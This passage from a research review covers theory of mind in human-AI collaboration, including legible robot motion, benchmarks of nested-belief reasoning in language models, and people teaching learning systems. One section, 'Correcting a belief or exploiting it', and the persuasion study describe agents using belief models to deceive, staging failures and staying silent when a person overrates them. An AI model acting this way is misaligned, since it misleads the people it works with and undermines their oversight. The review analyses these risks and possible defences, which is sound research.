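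In a second experiment, they trained an AI to make its goal easy to infer by giving it a bonus when an observer who followed the belief model would have inferred the right goal. They then showed 300 people short sequences of moves and asked what the player was aiming for. With AIs that ignored observers, people were right 55% to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right more often with AIs trained to be readable, and most often when the training used the more realistic belief model.

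The main experiment tested whether this kind of reasoning helps a team. The person and the AI scored only if they both reached a star or both reached a triangle, without colliding. Behaviour-AI trained with a simulated person who moves realistically but ignores what the AI is aiming for. Belief-AI trained with a simulated person who infers the AI's goal and responds to it. Another agent trained only with copies of itself, and two others, FCP and MEP, trained with a variety of artificial partners. The table gives the agents' average scores with simulated people over 10,000 layouts.

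| Simulated person | Trained with itself | FCP | MEP | Behaviour-AI | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays like the self-trained agent | 0.6245 | 0.6136 | 0.6131 | 0.5250 | 0.6177 |
| Moves realistically, ignores the AI's goal | 0.4902 | 0.5782 | 0.5927 | 0.6334 | 0.5755 |
| Moves realistically, infers the AI's goal | 0.6411 | 0.6255 | 0.6484 | 0.6574 | 0.7675 |

Belief-AI does 0.11 better than Behaviour-AI with a person who infers its goal and 0.06 worse with a person who doesn't. If everyone were one of these two types, Belief-AI would be the better choice as long as more than about a third of people inferred its goal.

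Yu and colleagues then paired 400 real people with the five agents. Belief-AI clearly did best and the self-trained agent worst. In one layout, Belief-AI moved up at the start to signal the star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. The self-trained agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same kind of goal. In another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to show a preference, and Belief-AI had no advantage.

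A similar experiment on a smaller grid gives stronger evidence. In its simulations, Belief-AI had an advantage of only 0.05 with people who infer its goal, and a disadvantage of 0.30 with people who don't. By the same calculation, it should do better than Behaviour-AI only if at least about 85% of people make the inference. It still did better with 300 real people. Real people don't divide neatly into two types, but this result suggests that most of them were responding to what they thought the AI wanted.

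The belief model was not very accurate. On the smaller grid, it matched people's guesses about a player's goal 58% of the time, while assuming that people would guess right would have matched 59% of the time. Belief-AI may therefore have succeeded because early, clear moves help almost anyone watching, and not because it predicted individual people's beliefs well.

The people here needed only first-order theory of mind, since they only had to work out the AI's goal. The second-order reasoning falls to the AI, because its best move depends on what the person thinks it intends. But Yu and colleagues put the model of the person into the AI's training partner, so the trained agent may have learned useful signals without keeping a separate estimate of what its partner believes.

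### When the observer knows less

Motion meant to reveal an agent's goal can backfire if the agent doesn't account for what the observer can't see. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2022) simulates an agent that fetches an apple or a pear while someone watches from a fixed spot. If the fruits are side by side in front of the observer, an agent that walks straight ahead and turns at the last moment keeps its goal hidden. Curving towards the apple from the start makes the goal clear, though in one example this took 58 time steps instead of 50.

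Now suppose the observer can see the apple but not the pear. An agent that curves away from the pear seems to be ignoring the apple and heading for something behind the observer. Walking straight to the apple would have been clearer.

Fukuchi and colleagues avoid this by having the agent keep three beliefs about where the fruits are: its own, the one it thinks the observer has, and the one it thinks the observer attributes to it. It uses these to estimate how the observer will interpret each possible move. It takes a detour only if this makes its goal clear enough to justify the longer route. If the observer can see neither fruit, the agent goes straight to its target, because no movement would make its goal clearer.

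They compared this agent with one that assumes the observer knows everything it knows. In simulations with artificial observers, the agent that tracked the observer's beliefs separately was easier to understand when the observer lacked information, and equally easy otherwise. In a study with 12 students, participants recognised its goal sooner but made no fewer mistakes. They seemed to cope with the other agent's odd detours by waiting longer before answering, and they rated the two agents as about equally clear. However, a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

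In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) extend legibility from paths to plans made up of separate actions, and also use second-order theory of mind to estimate the observer's view. As with paths that take a detour, clearer plans were generally less efficient, and some kinds of task left less room than others to make plans clearer.

### Choosing what to make clear

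An agent can make its goal obvious without showing the person what they need to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) studied people meeting a robot head-on in a hallway. The robot is obviously going to the other end, but the person needs to know which side it will pass on.

In the first study, with 45 people, a robot that signalled which side it would pass on helped people walk more smoothly than one that signalled its destination. People also found it more competent and less demanding, particularly when it updated its choice of side as they moved. In a second study, also with 45 people, readable motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

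Goyal and colleagues include distraction in the robot's model of the person. The person assigns an intention g a probability proportional to exp(−C/λ), where C measures how poorly the robot's motion fits g, and λ increases as the person pays less attention. Suppose C is 1 for passing on the left and 2 for passing on the right. With λ = 1, the person is 73% sure that the robot will pass on the left. With λ = 5, the same motion makes them only 55% sure.

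In some tasks, it helps if the agent reveals what it thinks the person wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the arm guesses what they are reaching for and helps. If a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction, the user can't tell which one the arm has guessed, so they have to keep steering even if the guess is correct.

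The arm favours movements that would be much more likely if the user wanted the tissue than if the user wanted anything else. It scores each movement's clarity by the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, then adds a score for progress towards the object. A movement with a probability of 0.4 for the tissue and 0.1 for the cup scores about 1.39 for clarity, while one that is equally likely for both scores 0. In studies with 20 people using a simulated arm and 15 using a real one, participants understood the arm's guesses better and put less effort into steering than with standard assistance.

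The arm lets the user form the second-order thought "it thinks I want the tissue" and use it to decide whether to let go of the joystick. The arm itself can reason more simply. It chooses movements that are easy to interpret, but it doesn't keep track of whether the user has understood them.

### A language model in the kitchen

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, that made burgers with a human partner in a game like *Overcooked*. Every 75 time steps, one part of the agent read the game's history and wrote a short note on the person's habits and plans, with advice on how to adapt. The researchers could switch off this part, which they call a theory-of-mind module. It is mostly first-order, though, because its notes are about the person and contain little about what the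 person thinks of the agent.

The 68 participants included in the analysis each played three games with the module on and three with it off. They agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when the module was on, but the effect was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.336). Team scores did not clearly change. Among people who could not exchange messages with the agent, the average was 181 with the module and 177 without it, and among those who could only send messages, it was 169 with the module and 176 without it.

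Before this, Zhang and colleagues had tested the agent with a partner that followed fixed rules. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it, and they concluded that the module significantly improves performance. But each average comes from ten games whose scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 26 and 30, so the difference could be due to chance, and the module may never have improved the agent's play much.

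Participants said they felt understood when the agent did jobs that complemented theirs. Zhang and colleagues report that some saw its behaviour as a division of labour, in which it might cook the beef because they were busy with the lettuce. Others looked only for regular patterns, such as whether one action always followed another. Seeing a division of labour can involve a second-order thought, if people assume that the agent has worked out what they intend to do next. The ratings don't show how often participants assumed this.

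### Why the gains differ

One reason is that mistaken beliefs did more harm in Yu and colleagues' game than in the card lesson. In the game, a team whose members misread each other's goals got nothing, and mistakes were common. Even when people had instructions about which goal to reach, they and the AI ended up at matching goals only 55% of the time. The card lesson left much less room to improve, because better cards save little time when the lesson is already going well. Callaghan and colleagues note that the task was simple enough for many people to find a good way of teaching any of the learners.

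The burger game may have had a similar ceiling. People could see everything the agent did and work around its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared only each person's best score with each version of the agent, which leaves out games where coordination went badly. Built-in rules also kept the agent cooking whether or not the module's output was useful.

The agent's model also has to fit the person. Belief-AI did worse than Behaviour-AI with simulated people who ignored its goal, and Seow and colleagues' predicting agent similarly gained nothing because it often mispredicted what people would do. A rough model may be enough for an agent that only has to send a clear signal, but an agent that comments on a particular person's mistake needs to be right about that person. If Ruth already knows that her instruction has dropped out, a warning about it wastes her time.

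Finally, it is not surprising that teaching became more informative while teachers' confidence stayed about the same. The card learner comments mainly when the teacher overestimates it, so a comment usually means the lesson is going worse than the teacher thought. A teacher who takes the comments seriously should become less confident for a while and then teach better.

### Correcting a belief or exploiting it

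An agent that can correct what a person believes about it can also exploit that belief. Fukuchi and colleagues point out that their method would work just as well for misleading people. The agent picks the action that makes the observer most likely to infer its true intention, and it can deceive by using a false intention in the same formula. Brooks and Szafir cite earlier work in which a robot used a second-order model to fool a human competitor. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) treats clear and unclear motion as a single planning problem with several observers, and takes its model of the observer from earlier research on making motion clear.

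Deception can depend specifically on second-order beliefs. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes a player who is hiding that it is on the red team. A certain move would give the player away if the blue team knew that red could see a figure called the general. Red may be able to make the same move safely if blue doesn't know that the general is there, so red has to consider what blue thinks red knows.

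An agent doesn't need a malicious designer to behave like this. Alon and colleagues' buyers misled sellers only because it earned them more. Suppose the card lesson ended whenever the teacher was satisfied, and the learner earned a reward for short lessons. The learner could use the same estimate of the teacher's beliefs to recognize that the teacher overrated it, and say nothing. People might not notice. Many of Callaghan and colleagues' participants said they couldn't tell the three learners apart, even though they taught one better.

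It is also hard to draw the line based on whether the person ends up with a true belief. Lee and colleagues' robot could fail on purpose so that its partner would stop overrating it. The partner's new belief would be more accurate, but it would rest on a staged failure. An agent could also say only true things but correct people only when they underrate it, leaving their overestimates in place.

An agent with shallow theory of mind is vulnerable to manipulation by a deeper one because it can't represent what the other is doing. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes a possible defence, which relies on the shallower agent noticing that the other's behaviour doesn't fit anything it expected. The agent then stops trusting its own conclusions about the other and acts to deter manipulation, for example by quitting the game even when this reduces its own reward. In simulated games, this reduced the deeper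 agent's advantage, though the paper acknowledges that a deeper agent could learn to manipulate the defence too. A person could similarly refuse to continue with an assistant that behaves strangely, but this wouldn't help against manipulation that seems normal.

When an agent keeps an explicit estimate of what the person believes about it, as the card learner does, developers could also record that estimate, compare it with what the agent actually knows or intends, and look for gaps that the agent detected but did not correct. The record would be only as good as the estimate, and Brooks and Szafir's program was wrong more than half the time. An agent like Belief-AI might have nothing to record, because it may have learned how people react without storing any estimate of what they believe.

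## Whether language models can reason about nested beliefs

The card-sorting learner estimates what its teacher thinks it knows because its designers built it to do so. Ruth's assistant runs on a general-purpose language model that nobody built to make such estimates. If it works out that she still believes the file is saved, it must use whatever ability it picked up in training. Researchers first tested for that ability with questions about stories, and more recently with games and shared tasks.

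### Scores on story questions

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) ran an early test of higher-order theory of mind in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, using models that are now several generations old. They wrote seven short stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think or feel and ten about plain facts. Five models judged every statement, while more than 29,000 people in the UK judged one each.

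In a study by Street and colleagues, GPT-4 judged 88.6% of the mental-state statements correctly, compared with 90.4% for people. GPT-3.5 did about as well as random guessing, and LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" every time. The researchers count the reader's own mind as one order, so their sixth order is the fifth order in this report. At that order, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%. The researchers say that GPT-4 exceeded adults, but the difference was not statistically significant by their own test.

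The human score of 90.4% is the share of statements that the majority answered correctly, and a typical individual probably did worse. The test also uses the true-or-false format that Wilson and colleagues criticised because people can often answer correctly without keeping track of every person's mental state. Human scores rose from 82% at the third order to 98% at the fourth, though an extra level of nesting should make a statement harder. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process for the deeper statements. Those statements may instead have been easier for some reason unrelated to nesting, although the researchers looked for oddities in the wording and found none.

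Hi-ToM, a benchmark from 2023, is harder to pass by luck because each question has 15 possible answers. The questions are about where one character thinks another thinks an object is, up to the fourth order. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, gave 400 of these questions to four recent models. The table shows the percentage each model got right when told to reason step by step. The last column shows its overall score with RecToM, the researchers' own method.

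| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Overall | Overall with RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 89 | 60 | 69 | 71 | 78 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 93 | 85 | 84 | 92 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5 | 100 | 95 | 89 | 84 | 85 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 | 100 | 94 | 65 | 63 | 59 | 76 | 100 (99.5) |

GPT-5.4 did worst at second-order reasoning, which Ruth's assistant would need. Its higher scores at the third and fourth orders could be due to chance, since there were only 80 questions per order.

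RecToM has the model rebuild the story as one character saw it, then rebuild that version as the next character would have seen it. In one story, Ayla moves Murat's chocolate from the drawer to the toy box while he secretly watches through the window, and their mother later moves it to the TV stand. The model is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

1. The model turns each event into simple facts, and the method keeps a record of where everything is after each one.
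2. It reduces this record to what Ayla saw. She didn't see Murat at the window or her mother moving the chocolate, so in her version the chocolate stays in the toy box.
3. It reduces Ayla's version to what Murat saw in it. In her version he missed the move, so for him the chocolate is still in the drawer.
4. It answers the plain question "Where is the chocolate?" from this last version.

If the third step used the full story, the answer would be the toy box, because Murat did see the move. Most of the children who failed this question made that mistake.

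Much of RecToM's benefit comes from the nested versions, and some from the written record. GPT-5.4 scored 93% without the record and 90% with an older method that only filters the story down to what a character knows. RecToM uses about 6,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question instead of 600.

The perfect scores depend on clear rules about who sees what. In Hi-ToM, characters see whatever happens in a room while they are in it, and a private remark reaches only the people in that conversation. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended settings may lack such rules. They also tested conversations that people join and leave, and GPT-5.4 with RecToM scored 97.5%. The remaining mistakes often came from assuming that someone who had heard only the end of a conversation knew all of it. Ruth's assistant would face a bigger version of this problem, because nothing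 in its conversation with her indicates that the storage service also sends emails.

### From answering to acting

A question about a story specifies whose beliefs matter and how they are nested. But an assistant working on a task has to notice, without being told, that someone's belief matters, work out what it is, and decide what to do about it. Researchers call the ability to answer story questions literal theory of mind, and the ability to act on an understanding of others' beliefs functional theory of mind.

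*EnactToM* tests how well language models complete a shared task and how well they answer questions about each other's beliefs. The models control two or more robots in a simulated house. Each robot can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. One robot may know which cabinet an object belongs on, while only another can put it there. After the task, each model answers questions such as what state another robot thinks the fridge is in.

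On the hard tasks, the seven models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly but completed only about 5% of the tasks, averaged over single attempts. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts.

The gap disappears on the standard tasks, where the models averaged 19% on both measures. Two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering, and the larger one completed 39% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The gap on the hard tasks is probably due in part to how the researchers made them. A program wrote the hard tasks using earlier tasks as examples, and 90% of those examples were ones that current models had failed to complete. This process therefore selected for tasks that models fail to complete, whether or not they can answer the belief questions.

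The researchers examined 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven cases, a robot had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had guessed wrong. In another, the only robot that knew the right table tried to message a partner it couldn't reach, then used its next message to tell a reachable partner something irrelevant. An assistant would make the first mistake if it told Ruth about the failed save only after she had sent the report out.

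### Outguessing an opponent

In a competitive game, a player's results depend on how well it predicts its opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two such games. They collected the model data between August and October 2025.

The first was an inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee chose to work or shirk while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employee did best by working when the employer inspected and shirking when it didn't. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's habits and accounted for what the employee expected it to do.

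People earned about 27 points a round, and GPT-5 earned almost the same. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked nearly every time and earned about 18. When the researchers told models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, GPT-4.1's earnings rose to 28, DeepSeek's to 25, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14 to 22.

Sohail and colleagues credit the prompt with improving the models' reasoning about the opponent. This explanation fits GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's choices better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so those two models must have improved for another reason. They may have varied their choices more, which makes a player harder to exploit.

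The choices of both people and GPT-5 best fit a strategy in which the player considers how its own moves affect the employer's expectations. Sohail and colleagues count this as second-order reasoning, but Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues treat a similar strategy as a way to track an opponent's reactions without attributing beliefs to the opponent.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it was the only player that scored better against higher-level opponents. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, its average score per round rose by 0.06 points for each extra level, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. To estimate how deeply each player was reasoning, the researchers used CHASE, the model in which Anne works out Sally's level. GPT-5 most often played exactly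 one level above each opponent, while people did so reliably only against level 0.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 adjusted to its opponent without instructions to do so, but weaker evidence that it reasons more deeply than people. GPT-5 had no time limit and saw a written list of the last ten rounds in each prompt, whereas people had three seconds and their own memory. CHASE also found no clearly favoured level in almost half the rounds, and the analysis left these rounds out. Within each group, the players who adapted more often did not clearly score higher.

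In a 2024 number-guessing game, some students wrongly expected ChatGPT to reason perfectly. A similar assumption about GPT-5 in rock-paper-scissors would have been much more accurate.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation with a game in which two copies of a model must choose the same word without communicating. Each copy plays a character with a profession. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon choose among "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best word depends on what each character knows about the other.

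| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the other's job | Stitches | It fits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon has only one job to go by, and the tailor knows which |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It favours neither job |

Both players also know who knows what, so the surgeon needs second-order reasoning in the second case. The surgeon should choose "scalpel" because the tailor knows that the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's job.

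Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, choosing the expected word almost every time in the first two cases. Most of the others did so in only 20% to 30% of games in the second case, often because the player who knew more did not account for the other knowing less. When neither player knew the other's job, nearly all models failed without an instruction to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With that instruction, most models still succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time.

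Here too, some models correctly described what both players knew but still chose the wrong word. More often, the models confused their own information with their partner's, or assumed that the word closest to their own job would stand out to everyone.

The results may overstate the ability of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. It may have chosen words that it easily associates with each job. The expected answers are also somewhat debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" in the list could guess, without being told, that the partner is a surgeon and sensibly choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues plan to test people on the game, which would show how many of them find "bicycle" the obvious choice.

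### Persuading without asking

A person can influence someone by finding out what they know and want, then choosing what to tell them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, does this.

In each game, a persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals over the others. The persuader knows all nine facts about how the proposals affect things such as safety or the speed of development, but the target is missing four of them. The target will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns everything, so the persuader has to be selective about what it reveals. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in some games but has to ask in others.

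The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. The next were people playing a role with assigned values, and the last were people with their own views. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, told what the target knows and values | o3, not told | People, told | People, not told |
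|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing a role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own views | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

With the program, o3 did very well when it was given the target's views and no better than chance when it had to find them out. Human persuaders who weren't told the target's views asked around six questions and revealed two or three facts. o3 asked nearly five questions but revealed more than five facts, which often spoiled its chances. Moore and colleagues conclude that people use a causal model of the other person's mind, whereas o3 relies on associations between what people say they want and what they choose. They accept that o3 may instead have had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it had learned, or coped badly with such an unhelpful partner.

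Against people, o3 succeeded half the time without being told their views, though it asked less than one question in every two games. The same conversations would have convinced the program only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Neither kind of persuader seemed to need careful planning when the target was a person. People often volunteered information, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could go along with the persuader without losing anything, whereas the program stuck with its first choice.

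So the people playing a role were not simply fooled, and they almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made from the same information. The results with people are also less certain because the researchers excluded about 60% of these games, mostly when the target's first choice didn't fit their values, and the 94% comes from only 18 games.

None of this needs second-order reasoning, since the persuader only has to consider what the target knows and wants. But it suggests that Ruth's assistant may make good use of what she knows if she tells it, and that otherwise it may not ask but may still persuade her.

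### An agent that adjusts its order

In the two-job game, two agents that both reason one step deeper can collide just as before. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent to avoid this. It estimates its partner's order of theory of mind and responds to the move a partner of that order would make, so it effectively reasons one order higher.

The agent keeps three imagined partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2. Before each move, all three predict what the real partner will do. The agent acts on one of these predictions, then checks all three against the partner's actual move. Mu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which prediction to use:

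- **Follow-the-Leader** always uses the imagined partner with the fewest mistakes so far.
- **Hedge** picks one at random, favouring those with better records. Each mistake multiplies an imagined partner's weight by about 0.37.

Suppose the three partners start with equal weights and only the order-1 partner predicts the first move correctly. Its share of the weight rises from 33% to 58%, and to 79% if it alone is right again on the next move. Hedge therefore learns quickly but still sometimes tries another order.

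The table gives average scores out of 75 for 15 rounds of the two-job game when agents could see only their partner's last choice.

| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 73 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 73 |
| Another agent of the same kind | 0 | 68 |

Follow-the-Leader loses one round with an order-1 partner because it begins by assuming order 0. It never recovers when paired with a copy of itself, because both agents make the same guess, collide, draw the same conclusion and collide again. Hedge escapes this loop because its random choices eventually lead the two agents to choose differently.

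The same pattern appeared when two agents had to get past each other on a small grid. Two Follow-the-Leader agents needed 21 steps on one grid and 27 on another, compared with 8 and 9 for two Hedge agents. In a symmetrical *Overcooked* kitchen, both types of agent finished in 44 to 58 steps with every partner, while poorly matched pairs of fixed-order agents usually took more than 90.

Adjusting matters less when there are more ways to succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the two-job game and made the models' choices more random. Pairs that had always failed now scored between 40 and 66 points. Pairs with orders 1 and 2, which had always scored 75, fell to 47 or 61, depending on which agent was the first player. The agent's advantage in the kitchen was also small when it worked with a mixture of partners, some of which weren't language models. It averaged 48 steps, compared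 with 49 for an agent trained by an older method that doesn't model its partner explicitly.

The researchers built the three orders into the agent and used a language model, Llama 3.3, to make the predictions. The experiment shows that a language model can help with nested reasoning when a program organises it, but not that the model would reason this way on its own. The agent also needs feedback to learn from, and it would have none on the train, where Ruth and the assistant choose only once and can't see each other's choices.

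### Theory of mind or shortcuts?

Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling co-wrote both the study that found adult-level performance on stories and the one that found most models played the word game badly, so the disagreement over these results doesn't divide researchers neatly into two groups.

Models may answer correctly because they recognise familiar stories. Street and colleagues note that Ullman lowered models' scores by making small changes to standard tests, and that Shapira and colleagues traced some successes to statistical shortcuts. Street's team replies that it wrote its own stories, which the models could not have seen in training. It also argues that a process unlike a human one can still count as an ability if it is general and robust. Memorised answers would not easily explain the Hi-ToM results either, because GPT-5.4 got many of those questions wrong until it followed a different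 procedure.

Another objection is that the tests don't require much theory of mind. Moore and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" can pass the standard false-belief test without thinking about beliefs. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) notes that formal models of such tests usually use an observer with no recursive beliefs, who doesn't expect anyone to reason about the observer. Hi-ToM's harder questions do require reasoning about nested beliefs, but none of those beliefs are about the model being tested.

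A model might understand its partner but fail a test of action because it plans badly. *EnactToM* tried to rule this out by checking that agents could complete each task when they all had everyone's private information. This shows that the agents could move around and handle the objects. But agents that already know everything have little need to send messages, so the check can't show whether a failure on the original task comes from misunderstanding the partner or from poorly planning how to use a limited number of messages.

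Street and colleagues also point out that a person can have an ability without using it reliably. For example, autistic people often pass explicit theory-of-mind tests but have difficulty applying the same reasoning spontaneously. Similarly, a model that fails to act on a belief may still be able to represent it. A model's success in a game also doesn't show how it succeeded. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the inner workings of the commercial models they tested. They cite studies of open models in which some internal activity corresponds to another person's perspective, but it is unknown whether the same is true of the larger commercial models.

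Ruth can work with her assistant without settling this dispute, but she needs to know whether it will keep track of what she knows without being asked. None of these tests measures what a model infers about its own user's beliefs about it. She could ask the assistant to state what it infers she knows before it acts. A similar instruction helped some models in the word game, but when the weaker models followed it, they often contradicted what the prompt had just said about who knew what.

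## How people behave when a system is learning about them or judging them

Ruth's AI assistant could learn how she likes her reports written from which of its edits she accepts. If she knows this, she may accept or reject edits to influence what it learns. For example, she might reject a semicolon she doesn't mind because she doesn't want one in every future paragraph. Her thought is second-order, roughly "if I leave this in, the assistant will think I like semicolons". If the assistant takes her rejection at face value, it will wrongly conclude that she disliked that semicolon, but it will still learn not to put one in every paragraph.

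People can also respond to such a system without thinking about its beliefs, because they have something to gain or because they feel watched.

### Why a person might teach

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. It usually assumes that the person does whatever best serves their own goal, as if nobody were learning from them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wants the robot to learn would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

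Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person and the robot as two players in a game. Both earn the person's reward, which depends on a number θ that only the person knows. Because they share this reward, the person gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, with no separate reward for teaching or learning. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the person. The researchers prove that the pair can do as well as possible if the robot chooses its actions using only the state of the world and its current belief about θ, and the person uses only those two things and θ itself. The person's best action can therefore depend on what the robot thinks she wants.

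In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot assumes that she simply makes what she likes best.

| What she does | Value of her items | Robot's estimate of θ | What the robot makes | Value of the robot's items |
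|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes two paperclips, her favourite | 1.04 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 |
| Makes one of each, to teach | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

She gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2 by making one of each. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, but someone teaching the robot would do it for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 random sets of preferences. A demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was teaching also visited other good spots, and the robot then made better choices on its own. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. The simulations involved no people, so they show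 what people could gain by teaching but not whether people actually teach.

### When the robot misjudges the person

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching it. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a robot needs to learn whether its owner minds people walking on her lawn. If she minds, she takes the path. If she doesn't mind and is just walking, she is equally likely to take the path or cross the lawn. If she doesn't mind and wants the robot to know, she always crosses the lawn.

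Suppose the robot at first considers the two possibilities equally likely, and then sees her take the path. If she is just walking, the probability that she minds is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. If she is teaching, it is 1, because she would have crossed the lawn if she didn't mind.

The next table shows how far off the robot's probabilities are on average, measured by the square of the error, so lower is better.

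| | Robot assumes she is just walking | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is just walking | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| She is teaching | 0.06 | 0 |

The worst result comes from a robot that expects teaching and an owner who isn't doing any. Milli and Dragan prove that no other pairing can do worse than this one in any game where the two share a payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. With a person who teaches, the robot that expects teaching does at least as well as the robot that doesn't, because it is the best response to her.
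2. With a robot that doesn't expect teaching, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because she has adapted to that robot.
3. With a person who doesn't teach, the robot that expects no teaching does at least as well as the robot that expects it, again because it is the best response to her.

They suggest that it may therefore be safer for a robot to take people's behaviour literally. But the choice also depends on how many people teach. In the lawn example, the robot that expects teaching does better on average if more than 60% of owners teach.

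The robot that expects its owner to teach it also uses a higher order of theory of mind. An owner who is just walking needs none, and a robot that infers her wishes from her route uses first-order theory of mind. If she chooses her route to teach that robot, she uses second-order theory of mind, and a robot that allows for her teaching uses third-order.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on recordings of 60 people moving through grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. The robot had to work out which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that someone would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. These participants were more likely to cross several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe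 tiles.

As the proof predicts, when people weren't trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching guessed significantly worse than the robot that took them literally. It also did slightly worse when people were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. With simulated teachers, it had done better than the literal robot.

One reason is that people vary. Only 70% of the would-be teachers fit the researchers' model of teaching better than the model of plain action. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The first robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

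A model that predicts people's actions better is not necessarily better at inferring their goals. If only one goal produces an action, the robot can infer the goal from the action, even if its model misjudges how common the action is. Correcting the frequency improves the model's predictions but doesn't help the robot infer the goal. In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, the model that predicts actions better is worse at identifying the goals behind them.

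The recordings are good evidence that people act differently for an observer who is learning. But the participants were teaching another person, not a robot. They also needed only first-order theory of mind, because "the learner will think orange is safe" describes a belief about tiles, not about anyone's wishes.

### People who know they are training an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool used the ultimatum game to study people teaching a machine. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

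In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Each proposal offered them between $1 and $6. About half of the participants had learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less than the control group did, although each rejection could cost them up to 15 cents of their bonus.

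In a second experiment with 335 people, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group. So people weren't just trying to get better offers for themselves later.

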